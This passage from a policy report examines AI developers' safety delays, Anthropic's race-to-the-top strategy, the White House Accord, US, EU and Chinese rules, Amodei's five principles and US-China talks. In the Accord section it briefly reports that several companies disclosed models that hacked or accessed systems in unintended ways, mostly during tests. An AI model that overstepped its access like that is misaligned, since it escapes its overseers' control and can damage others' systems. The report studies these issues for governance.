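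Sceptics mainly object that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to begin. Another commenter on the post wondered whether the company had finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement can bring legal penalties, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. But in October the company said the delay was meant to prevent theft of the model and trade secrets. The essay a month later also gave alignment as a main reason.

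Even a real delay may achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each of Anthropic's measures would postpone more dangerous AI.

| Measure | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait at Anthropic, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
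| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The model estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. All these estimates are very uncertain, and they cover only how much AI progress slows. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will do some good even if it hardly slows capabilities.

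METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier. At that speed, a year that included a six-week halt in all progress would still bring almost 1.8 times as much improvement as a full year at the old speed.

The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Part of the rise probably came from funds that had to buy the shares because a major stock index was adding them that day, so we can't tell how investors judged the delay.

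Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to hurry, because its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial interest in the company can appoint a majority of the board. This arrangement protects safety work from investors who want faster returns. Its weakness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), is that shareholders must trust the founders always to do the right thing for humanity.

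Outside evaluators could answer some of the sceptics' doubts. METR's visit shows that a developer can let outsiders examine its internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The 14-day wait needs similar checks. It applies to work on capabilities but not on safety, and the company decides which work is which. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge that distinction. According to Tech Trenches, he does not say that anyone will verify the wait or publish a record of how staff used the model during it.

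For now, the evidence supports a weaker version of Tegmark's claim. Visible danger led two leading rivals to accept weeks-long delays in some of their training, but both kept selling powerful new models.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also raise safety standards. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a careful practice is possible, and market forces then push its rivals to adopt it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives recruitment as the main example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

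OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed within the next five months. In 2026 Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within days. But all three companies also adopted exceptions for competition from rivals, so one company's example can make it easier for others to relax a promise as well as to make one. Recruits can reward only what they can see, and a published framework impresses them more easily than the computing power a safety team receives.

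Amodei acknowledges that a company leads others more effectively when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off. In his view, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race faster towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and even the best safety practices are still far from adequate. He adds that a company could set much the same example from second place.

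Anthropic's business plans strengthen this criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that the company plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei wants to slow this same process. Mowshowitz also concludes that, apart from letting evaluators in, Anthropic intends to pace its development only if the whole industry does.

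How far someone accepts the race to the top depends largely on how hard they think the control problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks good to anyone who thinks careful engineering and good intentions will be enough, but that if the problem is harder, the outlook is grim whichever company leads. Lifland thinks it is harder, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is much longer than America's lead over China, he thinks it would also require an international agreement.

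Dearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with a calculation. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, even though building quickly carries a 20 percent risk of disaster. OpenAI's leaders could believe the same about their own company, which weakens the argument. Each company would keep racing to prevent the other from winning, although at most one of them can be right about which is safer.

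## Common rules for AI developers in the United States, Europe and China

A common rule could free developers from this reasoning, because each would know that its rivals had to take the same precautions. By early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all had laws or agreements for AI developers. These differ most in the consequences for companies that ignore them. None limits how fast a company can improve the models it uses internally. A proposal by Amodei, in the last row of the table, would set such a limit.

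| | Covers | Main requirement | Who checks | Penalty | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Monitoring and audits | Auditors the companies hire | None | None |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking ability | Early access for the government, if the developer agrees | US government | None | Up to 30 days before release |
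| California | Large developers of the biggest models | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| European Union | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the largest | Test models, reduce risks and report incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
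| China | Generative AI offered to the public | Security assessment and registration | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service | Release waits for approval |
| Amodei's proposal | Frontier developers | Five principles, described below | Regulators, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | Regulators could block training or release | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next |

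### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. The agreement is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

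The companies also promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The promises cover training as well as deployment, which matters because four of the six companies had disclosed such break-ins, mostly during tests.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirement, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and testing method.

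Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" in place, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies need to have standards to audit against.

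Each company also sets its own internal standard, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards. Airlines, by contrast, all follow the same airworthiness rules. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which could eventually produce a common minimum. Judging by Gan's model, even a common minimum might not slow the race, because each company would still choose its own speed.

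### Thirty days' notice for the government

An executive order of 2 June 2026 addresses the narrower danger that criminals or foreign states will use a new model to attack computer systems before anyone has fixed the weaknesses it can find. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The next users would be "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together.

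The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty, though it might find it harder to win government contracts. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser on AI, says in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) that a developer could easily rush a model to market instead of waiting. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a 30-day wait uses up a third of its lead, and the rival need not wait.

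Another contributor, Raul Brens Jr., doubts that 30 days is long enough. The government needed about two months to organise its response to Anthropic's Mythos model. Keeping the tests secret is another weakness, since developers can hardly agree to respect a threshold they are not allowed to see.

### State laws and their penalties

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report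 dangers.

The law makes a developer's voluntary promises enforceable, because the developer can be fined for breaking its own published plan. But the developer writes the plan, so it can avoid a violation by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

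Anthropic supported both laws and a similar transparency measure in Illinois, SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. Anthropic's experience with Mythos had convinced him that the dangers were now clear enough for the government to require tests and block models.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. It might still follow the rules to protect its reputation, but a $1 million fine would not outweigh the advantage of releasing a model even one day sooner.

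### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

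All developers of these models must document how they work and summarise their training data. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce any large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act and lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still show in some other way that it complies with the law.

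The EU passed its AI law without waiting for the United States or China, and American companies have accepted its rules because they want European customers. This supports Tegmark's view that governments can act without a treaty. But the law mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. It will hardly affect a model that an American developer uses only to build a successor. Most frontier development also happens outside the EU, which has little of the world's AI computing capacity.

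### China's approval before release

China has controlled the release of generative AI since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, it must assess the service's security and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Matt Petit, writing in the same collection as deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, says the agency analyses code, requires safety evaluations before release and checks for political alignment. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

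The Chinese government has a power over releases that the American government lacks, but it uses this power mainly to control what chatbots say. The technical standard for pre-release assessments lists 31 risks, including attacks on the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy, but not the risk that a model might escape human control. Chinese regulators discussed that risk in a framework they published in September 2025, but companies do not have to follow it. China's 2023 rules also exempt systems that an organisation develops and uses without offering them to the public.

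Tegmark expects Beijing to stop its companies from building anything that could take away its power. The existing rules show that the Communist Party is willing to restrain Chinese companies to protect its power, whatever other countries do. But the Party was mostly worried about uncontrolled speech when it made those rules, and a developer racing towards AGI inside its own data centre would not need approval until it wanted to sell a product.

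### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants American law to cover this gap between development and release. His November 2026 essay proposes five principles for frontier developers, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out:

1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also report serious incidents.
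2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, somewhat as bank supervisors do.
4. After training a much more capable model, a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
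5. A qualified agency sets thresholds of capability. If a model exceeds one and its safety has not improved to match, regulators can block its training or deployment.

The fourth principle aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running away, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

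Suppose each new model helps to design the next. With a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is now trying, a developer could produce at most 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait at most four. The real numbers would be lower, because each model also takes time to design and train. The wait therefore slows developers little while each generation takes months, but it would slow them a great deal if AI cut that time to weeks.

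The wait does not limit how much more capable each generation can be, and a company can keep using its previous model for research in the meantime.

Only the fifth principle would directly make progress in capability depend on progress in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no thresholds. The agency would have to choose them and would face the same measurement problems as OpenAI's plan to limit perplexity.

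In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he also says that federal law should be a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Some politicians consider the plan far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Trump has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. By early December, Congress had passed neither a ban nor anything like the five principles.

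### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Tegmark predicted that the United States and China would restrain their own companies first and then coordinate with each other. But the two countries began to coordinate in 2026, before the United States had any binding national AI rules.

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

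The channel deals with a danger much like the one that led to the 1963 nuclear hotline. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think Washington had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. How useful the channel is will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Those details were still undecided when the two presidents prepared to meet again in November.

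On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this, and that Trump said in September he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Testing methods are among the easier things for rivals to share, since each can use them without revealing its own models.

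Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese state media reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The agreement would extend the November 2024 promise about nuclear weapons to other military decisions, but it would be at least as hard to verify.

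Competition continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

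So far the two governments have agreed only on steps that leave each of them free to race. Both see a common interest in avoiding accidents and want to discuss how to test models, which gives Tegmark's view some support. But neither has promised to stop its companies from building AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

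Chan also suggests that Trump feels freer to hold these talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, a comfortable lead made cooperation easier, as Anthropic's strategy predicts, and fear of a suicide race mattered less. But this is one analyst's interpretation of Trump's thinking, and the United States was already ahead before 2026. The break-ins that summer were new, and they had given both governments something concrete to discuss.

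### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to restrain it. Many critics suspect AI companies of seeking this when they ask for regulation. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says regulation lets firms with large legal teams write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down.

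An opinion piece, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), argues that Anthropic shares funders, friendships and family ties with the organisations that would evaluate AI companies, and that Amodei's rules would therefore put his associates in charge of his competitors.

Anthropic responds to the first charge by saying that small companies would be exempt. The framework it published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Le Pogam's company would presumably fall well below these thresholds.

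The exemption helps start-ups more than it helps companies that are about to become serious rivals. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one that has just reached $500 million. New reactor companies have a similar complaint about the nuclear industry's inspection body. Regulators could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

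The waiting period, however, could hurt the leading company most. If a law required it only for models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own trial does, the leader would have to wait after each breakthrough while its competitors caught up without waiting. A company that wanted regulation only to protect its position would be unlikely to propose such a law.

Ties between evaluators and developers are a conflict of interest, whether or not they have influenced anyone. Amodei's plan also allows government agencies to do the testing, so Hot Air goes too far in saying that Anthropic and its circle control all the institutions involved. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models before release, with the companies' consent. A law could also bar evaluators with financial or family ties to any developer.

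Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. A government that can halt a training run could use that power against a company it dislikes. Amodei would require regulators to follow a defined procedure. A right of appeal to the courts would help, but a company that wins its appeal after six months may already be too far behind its competitors to catch up.

### Would they hand the lead to China?

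Many officials and analysts worry that American rules would slow only American companies. Kit Conklin, another Atlantic Council expert, praises the June order because it lets the government address dangers "without ceding the innovation race to Beijing". He thinks compulsory licensing would let China win that race.

Amodei answers that the United States can tolerate some delay and can also slow China by other means. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait could delay dangerous AI by up to about five months. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead, but less than half of a twelve-month one.

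Export controls are the other means. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten them, and he wants to limit Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. If these measures widened the lead, American companies could slow down at less risk. But the measures would also make an agreement harder to reach. China's leaders have little reason to trust an American slowdown if the United States uses it to hold them back, as their reaction to the November restrictions suggests.

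How much this objection matters depends on what the rules require. Reporting incidents or isolating test computers takes almost no time, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject a rule that requires either. A long mandatory wait before every new generation of models could let China take the lead, and it would be much easier to defend if China imposed one too.

### Do promises without penalties change anything?

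The Accord is the second set of promises AI companies have made to the White House. The first, which President Biden obtained in July 2023, covered security testing, information sharing and labels for AI-generated content. After Trump won the 2024 election, journalists asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep those promises. Only some clearly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

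MIT Technology Review found progress on some of the 2023 commitments, including security testing and research on watermarks for AI-generated content. More work remained on public reports of what models can do and on ways for outsiders to report problems, both of which mainly help outsiders check on the companies. It is uncertain how much of the progress was due to the pledge, because companies had their own reasons to test their products.

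Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends loose promises by comparing them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, and he thinks a company will learn faster by trying a rough rule now than by waiting for a perfect one. He suggests judging companies by how often they revise their rules and whether they settle the questions they left open. His argument is also a defence of the commitments made by Anthropic, which he later joined.

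By his test, the Accord has made a modest start, since the companies accepted dates for some of its promises within about two months. But revision can also weaken rules, as it did when Anthropic and OpenAI revised their safety policies, so the direction of the changes matters as well as their frequency.

Voluntary rules have worked best in other industries when a regulator backed them, as with the vaccine makers' pledge and the nuclear companies' inspections. The Accord has no such backing, though its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, outsiders can see whether each company has named an auditor by 31 December, but they will find it much harder to tell how much that auditor is allowed to examine.
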